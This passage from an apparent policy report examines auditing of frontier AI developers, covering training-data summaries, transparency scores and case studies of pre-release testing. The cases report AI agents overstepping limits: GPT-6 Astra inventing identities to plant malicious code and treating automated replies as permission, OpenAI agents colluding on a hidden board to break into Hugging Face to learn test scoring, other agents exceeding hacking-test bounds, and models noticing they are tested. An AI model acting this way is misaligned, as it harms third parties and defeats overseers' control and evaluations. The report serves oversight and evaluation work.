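Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could remove much of this need for trust. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes how a developer could use them for fine-tuning. The developer commits to a fixed collection of data, then proves that each batch came from that collection and that it calculated each update correctly. It combines these proofs into one short proof for the verifier.

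The difficulty is speed. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a 32-billion-parameter model would need up to 53 minutes per update, and a pretraining run can have more than a million updates.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this problem by proving something narrower. The developer commits to a finished checkpoint, the auditor then chooses the test material, and the developer proves how that checkpoint performed without revealing its parameters. The computation the proof requires doesn't depend on how long training took. The proof would not reveal what the model was trained on, but it would stop a company from quietly testing one model and releasing another, if someone checks the released model against the commitment.

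For now, an auditor who wants to verify a data claim at a leading company mostly has to sample logs, compare them with compute records and question the engineers.

### Would deep access endanger secrets and security?

Companies have good reasons to hesitate to grant such access. Someone who steals a model's parameters can use the model without the developer's safeguards, and an auditor who works for several companies might carry one company's methods to another. Brundage and colleagues, who favour deep access, acknowledge that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

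They reply that the auditor can usually examine sensitive material without taking it away. Auditors could work at the company's offices or on monitored devices, and run their tests on the company's servers. For confidential documents, companies negotiating a merger already use "clean rooms", which are isolated places for examining them, and "clean teams", whose members take no part in decisions where the information could give someone an unfair advantage. An audit can also be divided so that no single auditor sees everything, and contracts can make auditors liable for leaks.

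An audit has to protect the auditor's test questions as well as the model, because a company that saw the questions could train its next model on them. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas inside a chip, could hide the model from the auditor and the questions from the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this on Nvidia chips with software from OpenMined, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

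These arrangements address most of the concern about stolen parameters. They protect ideas less well, because an auditor who learns a new training method can't forget it. But companies already accept a similar risk with financial auditors and the outside experts they hire to attack their networks. Auditing test results also requires far less detail about methods than investigating why a model improved.

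On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. They would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company which reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial, not technical.

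Chiodo's position seems too strict, because a public report that explained how to disable a company's safeguards would do harm. A better solution is for the auditor to see the unredacted version and state publicly whether the redactions are reasonable, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. They also recommend that when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, the auditor count the refusal against it in the conclusions.

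## What developers have published about their training data and tests

Most people will never see an auditor's unredacted file, so a newspaper that wants to know whether a developer scraped its website, or a researcher who wants to know why a new model is better, has to rely on what the developer publishes. Several groups have read and scored these documents. They found that some small, open projects publish fairly detailed data records, while the leading developers mostly describe their data so generally that two quite different training sets could fit the same description.

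### Scoring the EU summaries

The most detailed study covers the public training-data summaries that the EU has required since August 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) divides the European Commission's template for these summaries into 242 items, such as whether the provider lists the domains it crawled. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla, which funded the study.

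An assessor scores each item 1 if the answer is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if not, then multiplies the score by a weight for the item's importance. The results produce a transparency grade, which covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness grade, which covers whether people can find the document and understand it well enough to act on it.

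In January 2026 the team looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. It found four from smaller developers, plus a Microsoft file with a similar layout, and scored all five. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models did best, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. The other three small developers also scored above 80% for transparency. Microsoft's file for its Phi-4 model scored 33.3% for transparency and 24.5% for usefulness. In answer to the form's question about whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows the relevant laws on personal information.

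A developer can get a high score without disclosing much. Bria AI trained its image generators only on licensed data. The template requires little information about such data, so Bria could give short answers and still get an A for usefulness.

### From five summaries to eighty

The largest developers started publishing summaries around the time the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is marked version 1 and dated 29 July, although the model had been on the EU market since April. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, more than seven months after that model's release. OpenAI had the summary for GPT-6 Astra ready the day before the model's release.

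The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 training data summaries by 7 August and judged that 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By 2 December, it had found 80 and judged that 46 were missing (*GPAI Training Transparency*). MiniMax was the only Chinese company with a summary in August, but ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent have since published theirs.

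The timing suggests that the prospect of fines made a difference. But compliance probably improved less than the growth from 39 to 80 implies. Twelve of the 80 are Microsoft summaries that the lab has yet to grade, and some of these cover models released long before the requirement began, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2. The share of summaries judged missing also hardly changed, from 34% in August to 37% in December. Developers kept releasing new models without summaries while they added them for old ones.

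The count of missing summaries is also preliminary, because one summary can cover several models. The AI Accountability Lab reports in *GPT-5.6 Luna* that it found a summary for that model but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI made Sol by training Luna further, Sol may not need a separate summary, but outsiders do not know whether OpenAI did this. Google, which sometimes publishes one document for a whole family of models, accounts for 14 of the 46 missing summaries.

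In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard attributes most of the gaps he found to the law's later deadline for older models. That explains some of them, but not why he found no summary for Anthropic's Fable 5, a 2026 model.

### The pattern of grades

The lab had graded 64 summaries by 2 December. Thirteen got a B+ or better for transparency, and none of those came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral or xAI. For usefulness, 27 of the 64 got a D+ or worse. These are some of the grades:

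| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
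| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

The large developers lost many marks because they described their data sources too generally. Most said they had used Common Crawl but did not say which of its dated versions, so a reader can't check which pages a developer could have used.

In August, the lab reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template calls for a list of the most heavily scraped domains. OpenAI listed categories instead, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". Mistral did not name its crawler, which makes the crawler harder for website owners to block. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter out illegal content, so readers do not know whether it used them on a particular model.

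The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic 56.5% for transparency and 48.9% for usefulness. Anthropic scored only 18% for completeness on public datasets because Common Crawl was the only one it named. It also did not list the services it had collected user data from or the models it had used to generate synthetic data. OpenAI names some of the models that generated its synthetic data, which probably helps explain why its GPT-5.5 summary scored 93% for transparency in the synthetic data section, compared with Anthropic's 51%. However, the lab's *GPT-5.5* gives OpenAI's summary a D+ for usefulness overall.

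### How reliable are the grades?

One person scored each of the first five documents, and a second person then went through the scores with the first. They recorded no disagreements, but this is weak evidence of reliability because the second person had already seen the first one's answers. Scoring every item separately would have shown how often two careful people agree.

The authors also used their judgment to set the weights, which range from 1 to 25 according to how important they thought each item was. They acknowledge that they did not test the method with developers or rights holders. The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* explains that assessors assume an answer is accurate unless the document contradicts itself. A developer could therefore get a good grade for a false summary if it was clear and complete.

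How the scores are combined can also change a grade. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall score as the average of the section scores, but their published figures do not match this. The lab's methodology page instead describes adding up all the weighted items, which gives more influence to sections with many heavily weighted items. For Claude Opus 5, a plain average of the sections would raise the usefulness score from 48.9% to 58.9% and the grade from D+ to C. Its transparency grade would stay at C.

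The broad pattern is more reliable than the individual grades. Apertus would be well ahead of Claude Opus 5 under either calculation, and anyone can confirm that a summary has no list of domains. But the difference between a C and a D+ is too small to rank two companies by.

A low grade does not prove that a developer broke the law. The framework counts optional fields as mandatory to reward developers who do more than the law requires, so a developer could meet the legal minimum and still lose marks. The lab believes that low-quality summaries probably do not comply with the AI Act, but the Commission and the courts will decide what "sufficiently detailed" means.

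The grades also measure how well a summary serves people with legal rights in the data, which was the summary's main purpose. The list of crawled domains has the highest weight. Developers lose marks on one item if they use the field on illegal content to describe how they selected data to make the model more capable, because the template does not ask for that there. A summary graded A may therefore not help someone explain a jump in capability.

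### What changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are a good test of this because Astra scored much higher than GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 between them, but the lab found no summary for Sol, the GPT-5.6 version with published ARC-AGI-3 scores.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) repeats most of the GPT-5.5 document word for word. The table shows the main differences, with GPT-5.2 added for comparison.

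| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Amount of video | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Named public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl | Common Crawl |
| Period of crawling | 2018 to August 2025 | 2018 to December 2025 | March 2013 to May 2026 |
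| Latest data | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 August 2026 |
| Named sources of synthetic data | GPT-5, o-series and GPT-4 models | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 |

OpenAI states that Astra is not a modification of an earlier model, so it came from a new training run. OpenAI was still collecting data less than a month before release. It also generated some of Astra's synthetic data with newer models than it used for GPT-5.5, which could have contributed to the improvement.

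The dates could also help someone check for contamination. If the answers to a test first appeared online in March 2026, they could have been in Astra's crawled data but not in GPT-5.5's. However, OpenAI says that it collected "some data" no later than a certain date, which, taken literally, leaves open whether it collected other data afterwards. It also changed the start date it gives for its crawling from 2018 to March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed. OpenAI does not explain whether it used pages that someone else had crawled or changed how it answers the question.

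The summaries leave out details that the template doesn't require, including the mix of sources and the reinforcement-learning tasks. As an example of data it commissioned from people, OpenAI says for both models that experienced professionals helped create data on office-type "knowledge work". A company could greatly expand that effort, or add thousands of puzzle games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, without changing its summary.

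The size bands show some growth in video data between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. For text, many models already fall in the top band. Maynard found SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, in the same band as Gemini 3 Pro.

These summaries are still more informative than what OpenAI had published voluntarily. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes the GPT-5 system card's full description of training data, a single sentence that mentions public information, data from partners, and data from users, trainers and researchers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) repeats that sentence with the model's name changed, and OpenAI used it again for GPT-5.6, so these passages alone don't show how the data changed. The cards also include general remarks about filtering.

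### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each item the company has adequately disclosed. Twenty of the indicators concern training data, nine concern compute, and the rest cover other topics. The third edition, from December 2025, was still the latest when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported on it in October 2026.

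For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, researchers asked companies to report what they disclose, then scored the reports and gave the companies a chance to clarify them. Six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, did not submit a report, so the researchers collected those companies' information themselves with some help from an AI agent.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave AI companies an average transparency score of 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, how people use their models and what effects the models have. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

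Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows that some points are easy to earn. Anthropic got the point for explaining how it acquires data on the basis of a short passage in the Claude 4 system card. The passage lists public web pages, data from third parties and contractors, data from users who had agreed to its use, and data Anthropic generated itself. Other indicators are much harder to satisfy, such as those that require the five largest sources of each kind of data.

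The average score was 58 in 2024, but the researchers then changed the indicators and made several stricter, so the 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable. They also added four companies that scored between 14 and 32. Without these, the 2025 average would have been about 49. Some of the declines look too large for changes in method alone to explain. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

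The clearest evidence of a real decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing information they had previously published. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute (6 × 10^23 FLOP), energy use and carbon emissions, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these.

Companies usually publish test results for both capabilities and risks, but often leave out the details needed to repeat the tests. Only some let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which agrees with Islam and Zaman's finding for 41 openly available models.

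Companies that publish their models' parameters scored higher on average, although DeepSeek got only 32 and Alibaba 26. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

IBM's results show the risk of relying on a single score. IBM has the highest score in the index's history, but the Dublin lab found no EU summary for any of the four IBM models that it thinks need one. IBM may have published much of the same information elsewhere. Still, someone who looked only at the EU summaries would consider IBM one of the least transparent companies, even though the index ranks it as the most transparent.

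### The first disclosures in California

Early press coverage suggests that developers' first descriptions of their training data under California's AB 2013 were vague. An article from 22 January 2026 on the news site PYMNTS, cited in *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, is headlined "AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute". This is much weaker evidence than the Dublin study, which scored every document on the same items.

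The law makes vague answers likely. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law asks for "high-level" information without defining the term, and has no compliance mechanism of its own. The law firm Perkins Coie's *AB 2013* reports that an analysis for a state assembly committee predicted enforcement through California's general unfair competition law. Someone would therefore have to persuade a court that a description was too general, without a template or minimum level of detail to compare it with.

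SB 53 took effect after the index's December 2025 edition, so the index cannot measure compliance with the law. The index does provide a baseline for the release reports, because test methods and outside evaluation were weak points in 2025. A useful follow-up study would check whether 2026 reports describe test methods in more detail and name more outside evaluators.

### Why developers disclose so little

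In January 2026 Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working to understand the rules on summaries, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. The researchers also had trouble working out what an ideal answer to each question would look like, and they were unsure what a developer should do when it had modified a model that had no summary. They recommended a guide to the expected answers, more structured questions and a central website for all the summaries.

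Unclear guidance does not explain every omission, though. OpenAI must have known which domains its own crawler had visited, and the template's instruction to list the most important ones is clear.

Competition is a better explanation. A competitor could learn from a detailed list which sources a developer considers valuable, and xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013 relies partly on trade secret claims. Open Future, a European think tank, argues that a completed template would not reveal any real secrets, because all major developers pretrain on roughly the same public data. If so, developers have little reason to hide their lists of domains from one another, but the lists would also do little to explain why one model is better than another.

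Disclosure can also lead to lawsuits. The law firm Goodwin's *California's AB 2013* (2025) warns developers that publishing the required information exposes them to more scrutiny over copyright, privacy, bias and security. Anthropic settled one lawsuit over its training data, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion, and Reddit has sued the company for allegedly scraping users' comments. A published list of domains could give future plaintiffs evidence. Companies understandably want to avoid this, but that is a poor reason for regulators to let them keep quiet, since the EU requires the summaries partly so that rights holders can enforce their rights.

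In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue that if small teams can publish good summaries, well-funded companies can too. This is a good answer to complaints about the amount of work, but it is less convincing about the legal and commercial risks, because some of the small teams had much less to disclose. According to Maynard, the developers of Apertus and SmolLM3 reported no commercial licences, no crawling of their own and no user data. OpenAI reported crawling and user data, and described partnerships that can give it access to private archives.

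## Cases in which tests before release caught or missed a change

Companies' public documents rarely explain why a model improved, but in a few cases they show who noticed a change and when. The table compares six such cases. AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute.

| Case | What changed | Who noticed, and how | Stage | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Much better at long attacks on networks | AISI, in a simulated attack | Before release | AISI published the result and built harder tests |
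| GPT-6 Astra, hacking | Could attack well-protected systems unaided | OpenAI, in its own tests and expert trials | Development | Stricter security, some delay, limited access |
| GPT-6 Astra, scope | Attacked targets outside its task more often | AISI, in simulated tasks | Tested before release; comparison published after | Release went ahead with extra monitoring |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Did not reliably stay within its task | OpenAI, in internal tests | Before planned release | OpenAI withheld it |
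| Claude Opus 4 | Odd and overly obedient behaviour | Anthropic, in early checkpoints | Training | Anthropic changed the later training |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Agents left a test and attacked another company | Hugging Face disclosed the breach first | Internal testing | OpenAI paused some training |

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI tested it on The Last Ones, a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network that a model tries to attack. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus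 4.6.

The rise in completion rate from zero to 30% would, on its own, have made the change look more sudden than it was. Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through the attack. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the rate precisely, since three successes are compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 65%.

AISI limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered. The range had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment.

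AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, chance could explain part of the difference, but AISI found the newer checkpoint's cyber results stronger overall. It concluded that a notable jump in capability can occur without a new release. Anyone who relied on the first test would have underestimated the newer checkpoint. AISI did not report the cause of the improvement.

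### OpenAI classifies GPT-6 Astra as Critical

OpenAI itself noticed the jump in GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. Under the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

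On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Staff had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It confirmed the Critical level on 1 September and began releasing the model on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement.

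The tests included a check for contamination. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers. So it built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, between June and August. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra may have seen some of these flaws too, because OpenAI's training-data summary dates the model's latest data to 6 August. But the company had stopped crawling the web in May, which makes a large overlap less likely.

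Experts also watched Astra attack a widely used browser but could not give it any ideas. It built a working attack in 29 hours (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). The experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official version.

An outside security company, Irregular, found a similar improvement. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of long attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%, but the models did about equally well at evading detection, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI chose the stricter classification, although it could have used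 those results to argue for a lower one.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and warned that the public version's safeguards might block legitimate work. This is the clearest case of tests before release catching a jump in ability and changing what a company did. But OpenAI ran most of the tests, chose the threshold and decided when the evidence was strong enough. An auditor could have checked the dated results of earlier checkpoints to see whether OpenAI should have flagged the jump sooner.

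### Two tests of whether Astra stays within its task

OpenAI and AISI reached opposite conclusions about whether Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to attack things it had no permission to attack.

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra extremely hard hacking tasks and placed a tempting but forbidden system nearby. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into the forbidden system in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Partly because of this result, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one whose behaviour best matched what the company intended.

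AISI based its test on recent real cases in which models had tried to slip malicious code into other people's software. The model had to solve a difficult hacking task that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything the model encountered, so it could not harm anyone. In some runs, Astra invented identities, built trust by making useful contributions to a software project, and then tried to get malicious code accepted.

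OpenAI's system card, published on the day of release, included a first result from AISI. Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether internet targets were allowed, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled them out more explicitly.

AISI published its own account on 28 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. The earlier result works out at 12%. The higher figure probably reflects a difference in the test or in how AISI counted, and is not evidence that Astra had changed.

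The problem was therefore public on release day, but the comparison with the older models came more than three weeks later. Someone who read the system card on 3 September would have seen OpenAI's claim that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but the AISI results in the card had no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol that could have cast doubt on this claim.

Both sets of results could be correct. Training a model to avoid one kind of forbidden target may not make it avoid others, and OpenAI had designed its test in response to the Hugging Face incident. On 9 September, OpenAI added a clarification to the card that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

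AISI's result has an important weakness because Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly believed it was in a simulation, the test would be much weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network. AISI did not find this possibility very reassuring, because models in earlier real incidents had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated. Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, but it sometimes treated an automated reply as approval.

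Outside testers had little time to resolve such questions. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Astra for three days, including two with fast access and visible reasoning text. In about half of the samples at the highest reasoning effort, the model mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. The short period may have been hard to avoid, since a near-final version like the one Apollo tested may exist only briefly before release. Testers could still have prepared by working with earlier checkpoints.

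### A harder test, three months later

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and did not deliberately include a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI announced that two models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

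The tests had important limits. AISI turned off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security staff to respond to the attack. An error in the network's set-up also let the models reach internal services directly, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). This error inflates the absolute result, but it matters less for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol if that older model had the same advantage.

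AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI explained in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, but the public learned the result two weeks after the model went on sale. By then, GPT-6 Astra had been out for almost three months. OpenAI had already classified that model as Critical, so the finding mostly confirmed what it had announced. A three-month delay could be much more serious for an ability that nobody had tested for earlier.

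### GPT-6.1 Astra

In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it had planned between these two, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the same kind of behaviour that AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra.

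If these press reports are right, internal tests worked as intended, but the evidence is much thinner than it is for GPT-6 Astra. One reason is that even California law lets a developer that withholds a model keep using it internally without publishing a report on it.

### Claude Opus 4 and its training data

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) identifies the training data behind two changes in behaviour, though not behind a jump in capability. None of the earlier cases identifies the training data behind a change.

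Early versions of the model sometimes repeated details from fictional scenarios about an AI that deceives its developer. Anthropic had created these scenarios for an experiment and published the transcripts. It traced the behaviour to their presence in the model's pretraining data. Early versions were also too willing to follow harmful instructions from the businesses using the model. In that case, staff discovered that they had accidentally left out a set of fine-tuning examples. Anthropic adjusted later training to reduce both problems before release.

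One problem came from data that should not have been included, and the other from missing data. A complete list of the data used could reveal the first. An auditor would also need the training plan to find the second, because the list would not show an omitted dataset. The public EU summary would be unlikely to reveal either problem.

Anthropic could investigate because it had the early checkpoints, the data and staff who remembered the plan. An outside tester with only the final model would have seen much less of the behaviour and could not have traced it. Nobody outside the company has retrained the model to confirm Anthropic's explanation.

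### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably caused it.

METR investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. A tester who examined one agent at a time could easily have missed this, because much of the behaviour depended on communication between agents.

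OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring. It paused larger reinforcement-learning runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. Astra had not taken part in the attack, but the pause affected some of its training.

OpenAI later tested the safeguards then in its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the intrusion. This is the company's own finding, but if it is correct, the version customers used was safer than the one in the laboratory. An audit of the public version could have been accurate and favourable but missed the danger in the laboratory version.

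In a similar case, Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems during hacking tests because a partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The European Commission later questioned both companies about such incidents.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government tester, also lost control of its agents. On 28 July it discovered that agents had gone beyond the limits of its hacking tests. AISI reported 19 such actions across 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton) reports that AISI acknowledged active monitoring would have revealed the behaviour sooner. Testing earlier can therefore add risk if the testers do not contain the model properly.

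### When should an audit begin?

The argument for checking models before release predates these incidents. For its first AI safety summit, the British government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to companies' safety practices. Its chapter *Responsible capability scaling* recommends assessing risks before both developing and deploying a model. It warns that development alone can lead to harm if someone steals the model or if the model causes damage during internal deployment. The events of July 2026 are a documented case of the second kind of harm.

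There are good reasons to keep some checks close to release. An auditor cannot examine the system customers will receive, including its filters and monitoring, until then. An early checkpoint may behave badly in ways that later training corrects, as an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 did, so a public verdict on it could mislead people. Full audits are also expensive. Auditing ten checkpoints would cost $3 million to $6 million even at the most basic of Brundage and colleagues' four levels.

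The cost argument is much weaker for automated tests. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429 each. Twelve runs would cost about $5,000 and could finish in a few days if run at the same time. Building the range took five months, but testers can reuse it. A company could therefore afford to run such tests on many checkpoints and call in outside experts when a result was unexpectedly high.

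Those tests would detect a jump in ability, but they might not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI built its test with the forbidden system only after the incident, and according to AISI, how to find new kinds of failure is an urgent and open technical question. Inspecting the test environment would probably have been more useful. An auditor can check whether a model can reach the internet, whether agents can communicate and whether someone is watching them, without having to predict everything the model might do.

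This suggests checking different things at different times:

- Before a large training run or a dangerous test begins, the auditor inspects isolation, network access, monitoring and the means of stopping the work.
- During training, the company runs automated tests at agreed points, and the auditor receives the results without waiting for release.
- Before staff get access to a model, the auditor confirms that the company has run its required tests and acted on the results.
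- Before release, outsiders test the nearly finished system in depth, with and without its safeguards. They test it again after substantial updates.

Under the controls OpenAI has adopted for Astra, a model must now pass alignment tests before internal use, starts with restricted access, and runs under monitoring that can alert staff to stop its work. OpenAI runs these controls itself, so they are not an audit. An outsider could check whether the tests have ever blocked a model and how often managers allowed exceptions.

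The main objection is that outsiders would need access to a company's most sensitive work and might slow it down. METR's months of work with Anthropic's records and unreleased models suggest that such access is feasible when a company cooperates. This evidence is limited because it comes from one company, and METR was measuring progress, not approving each stage of training. A right to receive test results would cause much less delay than a right to stop training, and could be a sensible first step. The power to stop work makes most sense for containment failures, where waiting for a full investigation could put other organisations at risk.

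Release is too late to start these checks. It would be better to start them when a model with serious hacking ability can first act on a network, whether for a customer, for a member of staff or in a test.

### The cases nobody reports

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often tests before release succeed. A company that finds a sharp improvement may announce it, and an intrusion may become public because its victim complains. But if a model improves sharply at something that nobody tests or misuses, there is no case to report. A company that finds an improvement can also keep it confidential if it never releases the model.

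Retesting older models with new tests would reveal some missed problems, and so would comparing the findings of two teams that examined the same model separately. Suppose one team found eight problems and the other found six, with four in common. Together they would have found ten. If the teams' findings were independent and each team was as likely to find one problem as another, the best estimate of the total would be 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12, so about two would remain undiscovered. In practice, this estimate would probably be too low, because testers tend to use similar methods and find the same obvious problems.

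## Requirements that were dropped, delayed or loosened

A company can more easily keep a sharp improvement in its AI secret when no rule requires it to report one. The United States had such a rule for just under 15 months, and lawmakers in California and New York wrote others that they later removed. To assess each change, it helps to compare what an official or outsider could learn before and after it, and to check whether anyone has observed a loss of information or only inferred one.

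### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report three things about their most powerful models:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were protecting them;
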